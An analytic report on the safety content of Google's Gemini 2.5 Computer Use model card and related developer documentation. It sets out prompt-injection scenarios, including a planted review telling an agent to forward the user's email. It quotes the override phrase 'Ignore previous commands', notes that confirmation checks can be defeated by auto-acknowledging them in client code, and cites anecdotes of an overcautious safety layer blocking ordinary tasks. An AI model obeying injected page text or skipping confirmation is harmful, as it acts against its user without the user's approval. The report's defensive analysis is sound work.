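# The safety content of Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model card

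## What Google released in October 2025 and which documents came with it

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is an AI model that operates web pages. Given a screenshot of a browser window and a task in plain language, it outputs the next click or keystroke. Google DeepMind released it on 7 October 2025 to developers, who could build it into programs that fill in forms, make appointments or test websites.

On the same day, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), a five-page PDF ("the card"). A model card is a brief document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, performance, known limits and safety testing. A chatbot's model card mostly concerns what the model might write, but a model that controls a browser can also buy things, send messages and move files, sometimes on sites where its user has already logged in. The card is Google's main public account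 of how it tried to control these actions.

### A general model with extra training

Google built the model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, its general-purpose model from June 2025. It then trained that model further (post-training) to improve its control of user interfaces. The architecture and training data carry over from this base model, and Google DeepMind also relies on the base model's safety tests.

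Programs normally exchange data through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one piece of software can send to another. Many ordinary tasks have no API, so someone has to open the page, pick from the drop-down menu and press the button, often behind a login. In its announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), Google DeepMind gives this gap as the reason for the model. Google had already said at its I/O conference earlier that year that computer use was coming to the Gemini API, according to Neowin's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model outperforms leading alternatives on multiple AI benchmarks*.

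Google tuned the model mainly for web browsers. The announcement and the model card differ slightly on phones. In the announcement, Google says the model shows "strong promise" for mobile control and describes only desktop control as something it is "not yet optimized" for. In the card, Google DeepMind says it has not yet optimised the model for mobile or desktop, though the model shows promise on mobile. The card's wording is more careful, which makes it the better guide for a developer planning a phone agent.

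Google released the model to developers as a public preview through Google AI Studio, a web workbench for trying out models, and Vertex AI, the equivalent on its cloud platform. A user in the developer-forum thread *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND* quotes Google's definition of "preview": developers may use the model in production and will typically pay for it, but may face tighter rate limits and get as little as two weeks' notice before Google deprecates it. Google's reference page, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, lists limits of 128,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens. Tokens are the small units into which a model breaks text and images.

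### One turn of the agent loop

The model can only propose actions on a web page, and the developer's own program, called the client code, has to carry them out. The model and the client code repeat this exchange in a cycle called the agent loop, which Google describes in its announcement.

1. The client code sends a request to the Gemini API. The request contains the user's task, a screenshot of the current page and a history of recent actions. The developer can also strike actions from the standard list or add new ones.
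2. The model returns a function call, a structured instruction that names one action and its details, such as a click at a certain point. For some actions, a purchase for instance, the response also contains a request for the user's confirmation.
3. The client code executes the action in the browser.
4. The client code takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the page's current address. The next turn begins.

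The cycle goes on until the task is complete, an error occurs, or a safety response or the user ends it.

The late October 2026 version of Google's developer manual, *Computer use*, covers newer models, but the basic cycle is the same. In one example, a user wants a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii, and the model returns a click at x = 450, y = 120, aimed at the search box. These coordinates are positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid that covers the whole screen, whatever its real size. For a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the client code converts them to pixel 648 across and 108 down, then uses Playwright, a browser automation library, to click there.

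Google supplies the model and a separate safety service that assesses each proposed action before the client code executes it. The developer supplies the browser, the code that carries out the actions, and the environment in which both run. Google recommends running them in a sandbox, meaning a virtual machine or container isolated from the rest of the computer, and publishes a reference implementation that includes one ready to use. Developers who only wanted to try the model could use a demo run by the browser-hosting company Browserbase, according to The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps*.

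The developer receives the safety service's verdict as a field in the API response, and code that Google neither writes nor runs handles the last step before a click. Google tells developers in its manual that when the service blocks an action, the client "should halt the execution or handle the interruption". The model's safety in use therefore depends partly on how well each developer follows instructions.

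### The documents of launch day

Five sets of documents relate to the release, and the model card is the only one whose stated purpose includes safety performance. In the card's opening note, Google DeepMind distinguishes model cards, which give essential information, from technical reports, which resemble academic papers. The note refers readers to the Gemini 2.5 series technical report for more detail. By its own description, that report covers the models in general release, which do not include the Computer Use model because it is a preview.

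The second document is an evaluation note, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), which is as long as the card. Google published it because scores on computer-use tests vary with the browser set-up and the instructions given to the model. The note lists which actions Google switched off for which test, the question it asked the human judges, and the entire system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) for the Android test. It contains nothing on safety testing. Its final page credits more than a hundred people. Two of its links point to an internal Google corporate address, which suggests some haste.

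The third document is the blog post, which announced the model to developers and the press. Its short safety passage gives examples of harmful actions that developers can stop the model from completing, including damaging a system's integrity, bypassing CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and controlling medical devices. The card mentions none of these and instead gives everyday examples such as purchases, downloads and messages. The blog post and the credits in the evaluation note call the card a "System Card", but the five-page PDF itself is titled "Model Card".

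The fourth document, and the one a working developer reads most, is the API documentation. It explains the request format and the safety service's verdicts, and lists precautions such as keeping detailed logs and a list of permitted sites. Google revises it continually, so the current text differs from that of October 2025. In a June 2026 copy kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks such changes, Google warns that Computer Use, as a preview capability, may contain errors and security vulnerabilities, and that developers should avoid it for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected".

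The last documents are the Gemini API Additional Terms of Service and the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Both apply to Google's services generally, but Google relies on them in the model card, which states that the applicable terms forbid developers to bypass human confirmation where the system requires it. Because client code performs the clicks, Google uses a legal prohibition where it might use a technical barrier in a product it ran entirely itself.

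### The card, heading by heading

After the cover and the opening note, the card has four main headings.

| Heading | Parts under it | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Model Information | Description; Inputs; Outputs | The base model, the extra training, the scope (browsers first), and what goes in and comes out |
| Evaluation | Approach; Results | Three tests of skill at web and phone tasks, and a table of scores against models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
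| Intended Use & Limitations | Benefit and Intended Usage; Known Limitations | Two recommended uses and a short list of weaknesses |
| Ethics and Safety | Evaluation Approach; Training and Development Evaluation Results; Additional Risks & Mitigations; Mitigations; Frontier Safety Assessment | The kinds of safety testing, three categories of risk, the safeguards, and the reason for omitting an assessment of severe risks |

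The safety part takes up most of the last two pages. All of the card's measurements are in the earlier table of scores and show how often a model completes its tasks. Under "Training and Development Evaluation Results," Google promises results from some internal safety evaluations, but the card gives no figures there, only the list of risks.

On the page about intended use, Google DeepMind recommends the model for automating tasks in web browsers and for "engaging in transactions on behalf of the user", giving organising files and making appointments as examples. Errors in transactions can be hard to undo, and by June 2026 Google was advising developers in its manual to avoid actions that can't be corrected. The two texts are consistent if a person approves each consequential step, which Google does ask for. Still, a developer who read only the recommended uses would get a more favourable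 impression of the preview than one who read the manual.

The known limitations are those of language models in general: hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact) and weaknesses in causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning. Google attributes these to the base model and covers failures specific to computer use, such as pressing the wrong button, in the safety pages.

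### Early uses and replacement

Google's own teams were already using the model in production to test user interfaces when Google announced it. According to Google DeepMind, versions of it also powered Project Mariner, an experimental agent that carries out tasks in a browser; the Firebase Testing Agent, part of Google's platform for app developers; and some of the agentic features of AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. Outside companies in an early-access programme tried it for personal assistants and workflow automation. The card mentions none of these deployments. It describes a model that developers reach through one API tool and gives no information on the safeguards for the versions in Google's own products.

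The model did not last long as a separate product. On 29 January 2026, less than four months after the launch, Google added the Computer Use tool to preview versions of two general models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, according to its API release notes (Google, 2026). By late April the 2025 model's reference page included a note that the Gemini 3 models could do the job "without the need for a separate model". On 24 June Google added support to Gemini 3.5 Flash, including for the desktop, which the 2025 model did not handle. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes training that model against prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page to hijack the model) and two optional safeguards for businesses. On 25 June Google deleted its references to older models, including the 2025 model, from the manual's sections on safety decisions and prompt injection, according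 to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026).

As of late October 2026, the manual lists four models for computer use: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It no longer lists the model released in October 2025.

The date Google shut down the computer-use model is harder to establish. Google's *Gemini deprecations* distinguishes a deprecation, the announcement that support is ending, from a shutdown, after which the model no longer answers requests. The 1 June 2026 version of that page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the computer-use model. The release notes up to 13 October 2026 announce many other retirements but not this one. The only date comes from Tech Dev Notes, whose 1 October 2026 entry records that Google's documentation by then listed the model as shut down on 28 July 2026 and directed its users to Gemini 3.8 Flash or other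 Gemini 3 models.

On 18 September Google wrote that "the 2.5 models" were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them to existing users until further notice. This seems to conflict with the July date. Google probably meant the general models of the series, though it did not list them. The October list of supported models makes the July date believable, but the date comes from a third party's log of a Google page.

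Google kept the base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, available longer than the specialised Computer Use model. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November 2026, with requests due to go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notices. The Computer Use tool had moved from preview to general availability on 30 October. The November notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list computer use among a Gemini 4 model's capabilities, alongside function calling and code execution.

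## The risks the card names and the safeguards it sets against them

On the last two pages of the card, Google DeepMind names three categories of risk: intentional adversarial misuse, unintentional failure in ordinary use, and the release of sensitive or harmful information. It then lists mitigations without saying which risks each one addresses.

### Intentional adversarial misuse

Google DeepMind's one example of this category is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in a page that the model reads. The attack works because a language model receives the user's task and the screenshot together and has no reliable way to tell which words come from the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare reviews of three kettles, and one review tells AI assistants to open the user's webmail and forward the latest message to a stranger. The model may treat this as part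 of the task, and if the user has already logged in to the webmail in that browser, the attacker doesn't need a password.

Google DeepMind also includes a milder problem in this category, pages whose reliability is hard to judge. The May 2026 version of the developer manual, which still covered the 2.5 model, gives the example of a user who wants to buy a Pixel phone and an agent that comes across a "Free-Pixel if you complete a survey" scam. Google concedes "some chance" that the model will complete the survey. The scam is aimed at human shoppers, but it needs no hidden message to an AI because the survey looks like a way to get the phone the model is looking for.

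To counter misuse in general, Google DeepMind says it uses a monitoring system that stops prohibited actions and blocks dangerous sites, and it requires a person's approval for high-stakes actions. It does not name prompt injection as a target of any of these measures. In the launch post, Google DeepMind writes that it trained safety features into the model to address three key risks, including prompt injection. However, the only training it describes in the card teaches the model to recognise high-stakes actions and to follow a developer's instructions to ask before taking them. The model may have inherited some resistance to injection from its base model, but the card gives no attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that work) to help readers judge this.

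### Unintentional failure in ordinary use

The model can cause harm without anyone intending it. It may misread the user's goal or the page, then press the wrong button or fill in the wrong form. Google DeepMind is mainly concerned about irreversible actions that harm the user, but it also mentions failed tasks and data exfiltration, where private data ends up somewhere it shouldn't.

Small errors can have large effects because the model works from a picture. In a window 1,440 pixels wide, an error of 30 units on the model's grid moves the click by 43 pixels, enough to land on a neighbouring button. According to the table of actions for the 2.5 model in Google's manual, the typing command clears the field first and presses Enter afterwards, unless the model turns those defaults off. Enter submits many web forms, so an agent that types a customer's phone number into the wrong box could send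 it in the same action, before anyone can notice.

The safeguard is user confirmation before actions such as payments, messages and changes to files. It should work well when the model correctly identifies an action as a purchase. It is weaker when the model misreads the page, since a model that mistakes a "Buy now" button for a "Next" button would probably not request confirmation. Google's separate safety service might catch that mistake, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the card what information the service uses, so it's hard to say how often.

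### Release of sensitive or harmful information

The last category covers output that is hateful, biased, discriminatory, illegal or personal. These concerns resemble those in a chatbot's model card, and Google DeepMind gives no example specific to web browsing. The model mostly produces clicks, but it also types text into pages and writes a final answer, so an agent drafting a forum reply could insult somebody or include a private address.

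Google DeepMind addresses this risk with Gemini's content filters, which block harmful outputs. The boundary between this category and the others is unclear, though. A customer's health details could leak because a malicious page contained a request for them, because the agent chose the wrong form, or because the model included them in a reply. The card puts each of these causes in a different category, although the harm to the customer is the same.

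### Three lists that don't match

Google DeepMind also names three risks in the launch post and refers readers to the card for a description of them, but the card lists three different risks. Google's developer manual has a third set. The table arranges all three sets by what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | The card | The launch post | The developer manual (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets out to do harm | Falls under "intentional adversarial misuse", with no example | Intentional misuse by users | Part of "policy violations", which may be intentional or not |
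| A third party plants instructions or a scam on a page | The example given for "intentional adversarial misuse" | Prompt injections and scams on the web | Untrusted content and scams |
| The model makes a mistake with no attacker involved | Unintentional failure modes | Unexpected model behaviour | Occasional unintended actions |
| The model produces harmful or private content | Release of sensitive or harmful information | Not listed | Not listed |

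The model's own mistakes are the only risk with a separate category in all three documents. In the manual, policy violations include interfering with a system's integrity and controlling medical devices. Google Cloud's version of the manual, *Computer Use model and tool*, lists the same three risks and adds CAPTCHAs as an example of a security measure that an agent might bypass.

By late October 2026, Google had replaced the list in the manual's introduction with a single sentence about untrusted content on screens and errors in executing actions. The introduction no longer covers deliberate misuse by the user, although the manual still has safety policies that restrict what the agent may do.

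Google DeepMind separates intended harm from unintended harm, so the card puts malicious users and people who create malicious web pages under one heading. But these two kinds of attacker call for different defences, and the grouping leaves the card with no description of the most straightforward kind of misuse, in which a user asks the agent to do something harmful.

### Why it matters who the attacker is

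Confirmation prompts do not protect against a user who wants to do harm, because that user is the one approving each step. For example, a user might tell an agent to open accounts on a shopping site and post fake reviews. The defences that could work are a refusal by the model, a block by the safety service, or Google cutting off the developer's access. The terms of use also have some force, because the developer has accepted them.

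An attacker who writes a web page has not agreed to any terms of use. Refusing the user's innocent request would be pointless, so the model needs to carry on with the task while ignoring the planted text. Asking the user for confirmation is much more useful in this case, because the user of the kettle agent would presumably say no if it asked to forward an email. Confirmation doesn't protect a user who clicks "yes" out of habit, and an attacker can also aim for steps that look too ordinary to need approval.

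Misuse and injection also need different tests. To test for misuse, red teamers send harmful requests and count how often the model complies. To test for injection, they send harmless requests, put hostile text on the pages the model visits, and count how often the model obeys that text. A model could do very well on the first test and badly on the second. Google DeepMind reports in the card that specialist teams did red teaming "across the policies and desiderata" but doesn't specify whether they tested for injection, which a developer would want to know before letting an agent browse the open web.

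### The safeguards that Google runs

Apart from confirmation, Google DeepMind describes three safeguards of its own: a ban on certain actions, a block on certain sites, and content filters. It gives no figures for how well any of them works. It also lists pre-training (the first, general stage of training) among the places where it built in safety, but gives no details.

A monitoring system observes the model's actions and prevents "high-risk actions that are prohibited by Google policies". Google runs this check in a safety service outside the model, which is a sensible design because an attacker who has fooled the model must still get past a second system. Google DeepMind doesn't disclose whether the service reads the same screenshot as the model. If it does, the planted text that fooled the model might mislead the service too.

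The card contains no list of prohibited actions. The nearest thing to one is the set of potentially high-risk or harmful actions in Google DeepMind's launch post, which includes bypassing a CAPTCHA. But the manual's example shows the safety service responding to a click on an "I'm not a robot" box with a request for confirmation, and the sample code proceeds if the user agrees. Users can therefore approve at least one of the actions on the launch post's list. Google's documents don't make clear which actions the service blocks regardless of what the user wants.

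The manual was also unclear for a while about how developers would be told that an action was blocked. In May 2026 Google's description of the safety service's response listed two verdicts, allowed and requires confirmation, and mentioned blocked actions only further down. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/computer-use.txt* (2026), a copy of the manual from 26 June, lists "blocked" as a third verdict.

Site blocking covers sites "known to have illegal or dangerous content". Google DeepMind doesn't explain who compiles the list, how large it is or how often it changes. The list probably wouldn't include a scam page that went up that morning, and it wouldn't include a large shopping site that happens to carry a hostile review. Blocking may also come too late when the model clicks a link. The service can check an address that the model proposes to visit, but after a click the client code reports the new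 address only once the page has loaded. Google may have a way around this that it hasn't described.

The card lists content filters under a heading about screening inputs and outputs, though the text beneath it mentions blocking only for harmful outputs. Such filters suit a model that writes, but they have less text to examine here because a click at a pair of coordinates contains no offensive words, whatever the button does. They can still check the text that the model types or gives as its answer.

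Under the same heading, Google DeepMind mentions system instructions that guide the model's behaviour. These instructions are also text that the model reads, and many injections try to persuade the model to disregard them. System instructions therefore probably help more against accidents than against a determined attacker.

### The measures left to the developer

Google leaves a good deal to developers. The launch post urges them to test their systems thoroughly before launch, and the manual has a list of recommended precautions. Besides user confirmation, the May 2026 version of Google's list had six:

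- **A secure environment.** The agent runs in a sandbox or in a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions.
- **Input sanitising.** The developer cleans user-written text before it goes into a prompt.
- **Content guardrails.** Separate safety tools check the user's input, the data going into and out of tools, and the agent's responses for inappropriate content, injection and attempts to defeat the model's safety rules.
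- **Allowlists and blocklists.** The developer restricts which sites the agent can visit and what it can do there.
- **Logging.** The client code records prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions that it finally carried out.
- **A consistent screen.** Each task starts from a known, clean state, because pop-ups and changed layouts can confuse the model.

A sandbox protects the host computer but not the accounts the user has opened inside it, so an agent with access to someone's email can still send messages from an isolated machine. The suggested dedicated browser profile is more relevant to this risk, provided the developer logs in only to the accounts the task requires.

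Google calls input sanitising "a helpful layer of security" but not a replacement for a secure environment. The advice covers text that users write, so it doesn't address instructions injected into a web page, which reach the model as part of an image.

The most effective safeguard is probably the allowlist, which Google rates as more secure than a blocklist. An agent that can visit only a company's own booking system will see few web pages written by strangers. But a short allowlist also greatly limits what the agent can do. Google's manual suggests using the agent for research across various websites, including prices and reviews from online shops. A short allowlist would rule out much of that research, and the reviews on permitted sites would still be written by strangers.

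Logging lets a developer reconstruct an incident afterwards, but doesn't prevent one. Recording both the proposed and the executed actions is useful because they can differ when the client code has a bug or the user refuses a step. The logs will also contain screenshots of whatever was on screen, including private pages, so the developer has another store of sensitive data to protect. Google doesn't mention this drawback in the list.

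Developers can also exclude individual actions. Google's example for the 2.5 model excludes the drag-and-drop command, and the same setting works for the other commands. This control is cruder than a safety policy, but it depends less on the model's judgement, especially if the client code also refuses to carry out excluded commands.

### The screenshot check that came in 2026

In May 2026, a developer who wanted to detect injections had to use the separate guardrails on that list. On 24 June, Google released a detection feature with the Computer Use tool for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When a developer turns it on, Google checks each screenshot for hidden adversarial instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. The manual's example of such an instruction is "Ignore previous commands".

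The check is off by default. In the late October version of the manual, Google limits it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models, which appears to exclude Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the oldest of the four supported models. The 2.5 model never had it. In the June copy kept by Tech Dev Notes, the fuller code sample for Gemini 3.5 Flash turns the check on. The sample for the 2.5 model, by then labeled "Legacy", has no such setting. The shortest sample, which a hurried developer is most likely to copy, leaves the check off even for the newer model.

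Google doesn't give a reason for the default. It may be that a false alarm would stop a legitimate task, or that scanning every screenshot might slow the agent down. A developer has to know about injection already to look for the setting.

The check also covers only part of what Google means by untrusted content. The free-Pixel survey contains no instruction to ignore anything, so a scanner that looks for adversarial instructions might well pass it. Google Cloud describes the check slightly more broadly, as a test of whether a screenshot could introduce an injection attack, but that still doesn't cover fraud.

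Google also became more specific about training. The 2025 launch post mentions only safety features trained into the model. In its June 2026 announcement, Google described "targeted adversarial training" for computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash, meaning practice against simulated attacks, as a way to reduce some of the injection risk. The announcement gave no success rates, and The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that no published research or red-team results back the claim. The announcement is better evidence that Google took injection seriously by mid-2026 than that it had the problem under control.

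### Transactions on the user's behalf

In the model card, Google DeepMind recommends the model for transactions on the user's behalf, but in the manual, Google warns developers against using it with sensitive data or where nobody could correct an error. How much the recommendation and the warning conflict depends on what counts as a transaction.

The card uses the word loosely. An "i.e." before its two examples, organising files and making appointments, suggests that Google DeepMind means only these. On the last page, however, the same word covers financial and retail payments. A developer could reasonably conclude that the card recommends the model for shopping.

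Appointments fit the manual's advice best, since a user can normally cancel one, although a medical appointment would involve health data. Organising files is riskier than it sounds, because the user can move a misplaced file back but may not be able to recover one that the agent has deleted or overwritten. The model card lists modifying and managing files among the actions that need human approval. Payments fit worst, because they usually involve card or account details and some, such as a transfer to the wrong person, are very hard to reverse.

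User confirmation largely reconciles the two documents on irreversible errors, but it does less for sensitive data. Google DeepMind requires confirmation before the agent opens health or financial records, but once the user agrees, the client code sends the model screenshots that contain those records. A later page could then contain an injected instruction to type a detail from them into an ordinary search box. The safety service may not flag that action because it looks routine.

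In one demonstration in the launch post, Google DeepMind asks the agent to collect the details of every pet with a California residency from a sign-up site, enter them in a spa's customer database and book a follow-up visit. The manual's sample safety instructions, which developers can choose to adopt, require the user's explicit permission before the agent moves user data between systems. An agent following those instructions would probably have had to stop and ask partway through the demonstration.

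The manual's suggested uses are more cautious than the card's. The manual lists data entry and form filling, testing web applications, and researching prices and reviews across websites "to inform a purchase", but not making the purchase itself.

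## How user confirmation works

Google DeepMind describes user confirmation at greater length than any other safeguard in the card. One paragraph covers training and another covers the running system, and they describe different mechanisms. The mechanism in the training paragraph depends on an instruction that the developer has to write.

### The model's question and the safety service's demand

In the training paragraph, Google DeepMind claims only that it trained the model to follow a developer's system instructions to ask the user for confirmation before a high-stakes action. Without such an instruction, the model may sometimes ask anyway because it has learned to recognise purchases, but developers can't rely on this. According to the launch post, developers can also use the instruction to make the agent refuse certain actions.

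The model card also describes a safety service that can require user confirmation regardless of the developer's instructions, so even an agent with no system instructions gets these requests.

The safety service's request for confirmation reaches the client code as a field called `safety_decision`, attached to the proposed action, which a program can easily test for, while the model's own request is ordinary text. In its manual's sample system instruction, Google tells the model to write a "final response" when it needs the user's confirmation. But Google's sample agent loop treats any response without a proposed action as the end of the task. It prints "Agent finished" with the model's text, then closes the browser.

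A developer who combined the two samples would get an agent that fills in an order form, asks whether to buy, and stops before the user can answer. The fix is simply to pass the answer back and continue, but Google's samples don't include it. The late October 2026 version of the manual has a better pattern, in which the developer gives the model a custom function named `yield_to_user`. When an action looks unsafe or ambiguous, the model calls this function and gives a reason, so the client code can recognise the question.

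### One purchase, step by step

The version of Google's manual closest to the launch is the Indonesian edition, *Penggunaan Komputer*, as it stood in November 2025. Its sample code names the 2.5 model, and the English edition of May 2026 describes the same protocol. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, and the agent has reached the payment page.

1. The model looks at the latest screenshot and proposes a click on the "Place order" button, giving the coordinates.
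2. The API response includes a `safety_decision` next to those coordinates. It has two parts: the decision itself, here `require_confirmation`, and an explanation for the user.
3. The client code finds the field and holds back the click. Google's sample code prints a warning in red and the explanation, then asks whether to proceed. It accepts only some form of yes or no and repeats the question until it gets one.
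4. The user types "yes". The client code records a `safety_acknowledgement` and clicks the button.
5. The client code takes a screenshot of the new page and sends it to the model with the page's address and the acknowledgement. The model sees the receipt and finishes the task.

The client code sends the acknowledgement with the screenshot taken after the click, so Google's servers receive it only once the shop has the order. The API can check that the client code reported an approval, but it can't delay the purchase until it receives one.

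The user approves a written explanation of an action, but the client code clicks a point on the screen. If a banner loads before the user answers and pushes the button down the page, the click lands on whatever took its place. Google's sample system instruction addresses this for the model's own questions by telling the model to get the latest screen after a confirmation. The sample code for the safety service's requests has no such step. A developer could add one by taking a second screenshot after the user answers and checking that the button hasn't moved.

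It isn't clear whether the explanation comes from the model or from the safety service, which Google describes as separate. Google's example is in the first person ("I have encountered a CAPTCHA challenge"), which reads like the model's own account. If the model does write it, text planted on a page could affect how the agent describes the action to the user. For example, the agent might describe a payment to a stranger as a step needed to unlock a page's reviews. Client code can reduce this risk by also displaying the site's address and the proposed action, which Google's sample prompt leaves out.

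### Refusals and missing verdicts

If the user refuses, the client code must not execute the action. The developer can then send the model other feedback or end the task. If the model gets feedback, its task is still to buy a kettle, so it may look for another way to do so. Google's sample code ends the task and prints "Terminating agent loop".

When the user refuses a step, however, the printed sample's `break` command exits only the loop that works through the current turn's actions. The outer loop would continue unless the developer adds code to stop it. The model can propose several actions in one turn, so any actions before the refused step have already happened. In the kettle example, the item stays in the basket and the user's address stays in the form.

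Usually, the service returns no `safety_decision`. Google then allows the client code to execute the action, just as it does after an explicit "allowed". This makes sense for scrolling and most clicks, which would be tedious to confirm one by one. But the client code can't distinguish an action that the service correctly classified as safe from one that it misclassified. If the service doesn't recognise "Place order" as a payment, the agent makes the purchase without asking the user.

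An inconsistency in Google's documentation could also disable the check by accident. Google Cloud's June 2026 manual uses the name `safety_response` for the field in its running text, but `safety_decision` in the sample response and sample code. Client code written from the text would look for a field that the sample response doesn't contain. Because a missing verdict counts as permission, the code would then treat every action as allowed.

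### Which actions count as high-stakes

Google did not publish a complete list of the actions for which the 2.5 model's safety service requires confirmation. It gives examples in four places: the card's training paragraph, the card's paragraph on the safety service, the launch post, and the manual's sample system instruction. A dash in the table means only that the text has no such example.

| Action | Card, on training | Card, on the safety service | Launch post | Manual's sample instruction |
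|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Purchases | Financial and retail payments | Purchases | Purchases, transfers, regulated goods, gambling |
| Communicating | Sending communications | Sending communications | — | Emails, chat messages, public posts |
| Handling files | Downloading | Modifying or managing | — | Downloading, saving, sharing |
| Sensitive records | — | Accessing health or financial records | — | Accessing or changing health, financial or government records |
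| Agreements | — | — | — | Terms of service, privacy policies, cookie banners |
| CAPTCHAs | — | — | Bypassing them | Solving or bypassing them |
| Identity | — | — | — | Logging in, impersonation |
| Browser data | — | — | — | History, bookmarks, saved passwords |
| System security and medical devices | — | — | Harming a system, compromising security, controlling a device | — |

Spending money is the only action that appears in all four columns. In the launch post, Google DeepMind says purchases require confirmation, but for the other actions in that column it only offers developers ways to stop the model.

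The manual's sample instruction has the longest list of actions that need confirmation, but it is optional. For any action outside the list, the instruction is to go ahead without asking. The list doesn't include deleting a file on the user's own computer, so a model that followed the instruction literally could delete one without asking. The developer would then depend on the safety service, which the card describes as covering file management.

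Under the sample, the model should also do all the preparation first, such as filling in the form or typing the message, and ask only before the final click. This spares the user a question for every field and lets them see the finished order before deciding. But a web page can read text as soon as the agent types it, so a dishonest shop may have the user's address before the user says no. And because the 2.5 model's typing command presses Enter by default, filling in the last field could submit the form before the model asks.

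Neither paragraph of the card mentions cookie banners, but Google's manual gives clicking on an "accept cookie banner" as its example of an action that requires confirmation. An agent that compares prices across shops will encounter many such banners.

### The CAPTCHA example

Google's instructions are hardest to follow for CAPTCHAs. In the manual's "I'm not a robot" example, the explanation shown to the user includes the words "I need you to complete the challenge", which suggests that the user should tick the box. But the sample code clicks the box once the user types "yes", so if the user had already ticked it, the agent would click it again.

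The sample system instruction has the same problem. It forbids the model from ever attempting to solve or bypass a CAPTCHA, then requires it to ask the user for confirmation before doing so. Perhaps Google means that the user's approval lifts the ban, or that the user should solve the puzzle while the agent waits. The difference matters to the website's operator, who has no say in whether the user approves. Google Cloud counts bypassing CAPTCHAs as a policy violation and makes no exception for attempts the user has approved.

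On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) tried Browserbase's hosted demo and saw the agent go to Google's home page and apparently solve a CAPTCHA to run a search. He published a post with a screenshot, then learned that Browserbase's own software includes a CAPTCHA solver. A longer video showed that this software had solved the puzzle while Gemini was still processing it. Willison retracted the post and deleted several social media messages about it.

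The retraction removes the evidence that Gemini solved a CAPTCHA without asking, but it doesn't show that the model would have asked, because Browserbase's software solved the CAPTCHA first. The episode also illustrates a limit of the protocol, because the safety service assesses only actions the model proposes. When the browser itself acts, there is nothing to attach a `safety_decision` to. Someone watching the screen would find it hard to tell whether the model or the browser had acted, as Willison did.

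### Who has to confirm, and what makes the developer ask

In the card, Google DeepMind requires human confirmation "from a developer or user", but in the launch post and the manual, it requires confirmation from the end user. The difference doesn't matter to a programmer who runs an agent for personal use, but it matters to a company whose agent reorders stock overnight, when no end user is present. Under the manual, the agent must wait for an end user, while the card's wording could allow a developer to approve the order. Google DeepMind doesn't explain whether the developer must review each order or may approve the whole routine in advance. The manual is the safer guide because it specifies what an application must do.

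Developers ask users for confirmation mainly because Google's terms forbid bypassing it, a rule the manual repeats. Google Cloud's *Penggunaan komputer*, an Indonesian edition from September 2026, still contained the rule. It covers only the confirmations that Google's system requests, so a developer who doesn't ask the user about an action the service allowed has not broken it.

The API also checks that the function response acknowledges the safety decision. *ComputerUseToolset*, a GitHub bug report by anant-acog, describes using the 2.5 model to collect information from a company's web page through Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents. At one click the kit displayed a safety prompt and the developer chose "Yes", but the next request failed with an error message that the safety decision "must be acknowledged in the corresponding function response". The developer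 suspected that the kit had left out the acknowledgement field.

The API rejects a client that ignores a safety decision. This helps catch carelessness, because a developer who forgot to handle these decisions would see the error in testing. It does much less to stop a developer who wants to skip the prompt, since one line of client code can set the acknowledgement every time. In the GitHub case, the API rejected a request even though a person had approved the action. A program that sent the acknowledgement without asking anyone would presumably pass.

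Google could look for indirect signs of this. For example, a series of approvals that each arrive within half a second probably doesn't come from a person reading the explanations. Google's documents don't mention such monitoring. It would be a stronger barrier if Google displayed the confirmation prompt itself, but the agent runs inside the developer's program, where Google has no way to display one.

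### What Google doesn't report

The model card doesn't report how often the safety service misses a high-stakes action, which a developer would want to know when deciding how far to trust confirmation. OpenAI has published confirmation rates for its own computer-use agent. Small error rates add up over repeated use. If the service missed 5% of purchases (an invented figure), a user who made 20 purchases through the agent would have a 64% chance of at least one going through without a prompt. Most of those purchases would be ones the user wanted, so a missed prompt would matter only for the few that went wrong.

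A system instruction from the developer should help, because the model then also asks the user for confirmation. How much it helps depends on how often the model and the service miss the same purchases. If each misses one purchase in ten and their errors are unrelated, both miss about one in a hundred. If the same misleading buttons cause both to fail, the figure stays close to one in ten. The card has no data for estimating this overlap.

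Google DeepMind also doesn't report how often the service asks for confirmation unnecessarily. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions (another invented number), more than half of 40-step tasks would include at least one needless prompt. The GitHub report may be an example, since the developer had asked only for information from a public page. But it is a single case, and the purpose of the click is unclear from the report.

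Developers have complained about Google's outright blocks too. In *Keep getting blockReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Raanan reported that the 2.5 model refused to work on the web page of one device on a local network, while the same prompt worked on another device. A reply suggested that the safety layer scans screenshots for sensitive information, such as serial numbers or cryptographic keys. If so, the check examines the screen, which the card doesn't specify. Another participant wrote that searches for the best restaurants also triggered blocks. These anecdotes are about blocked requests, so they don't show how often confirmation prompts appear, but they suggest that the wider safety system was sometimes overcautious with this model.

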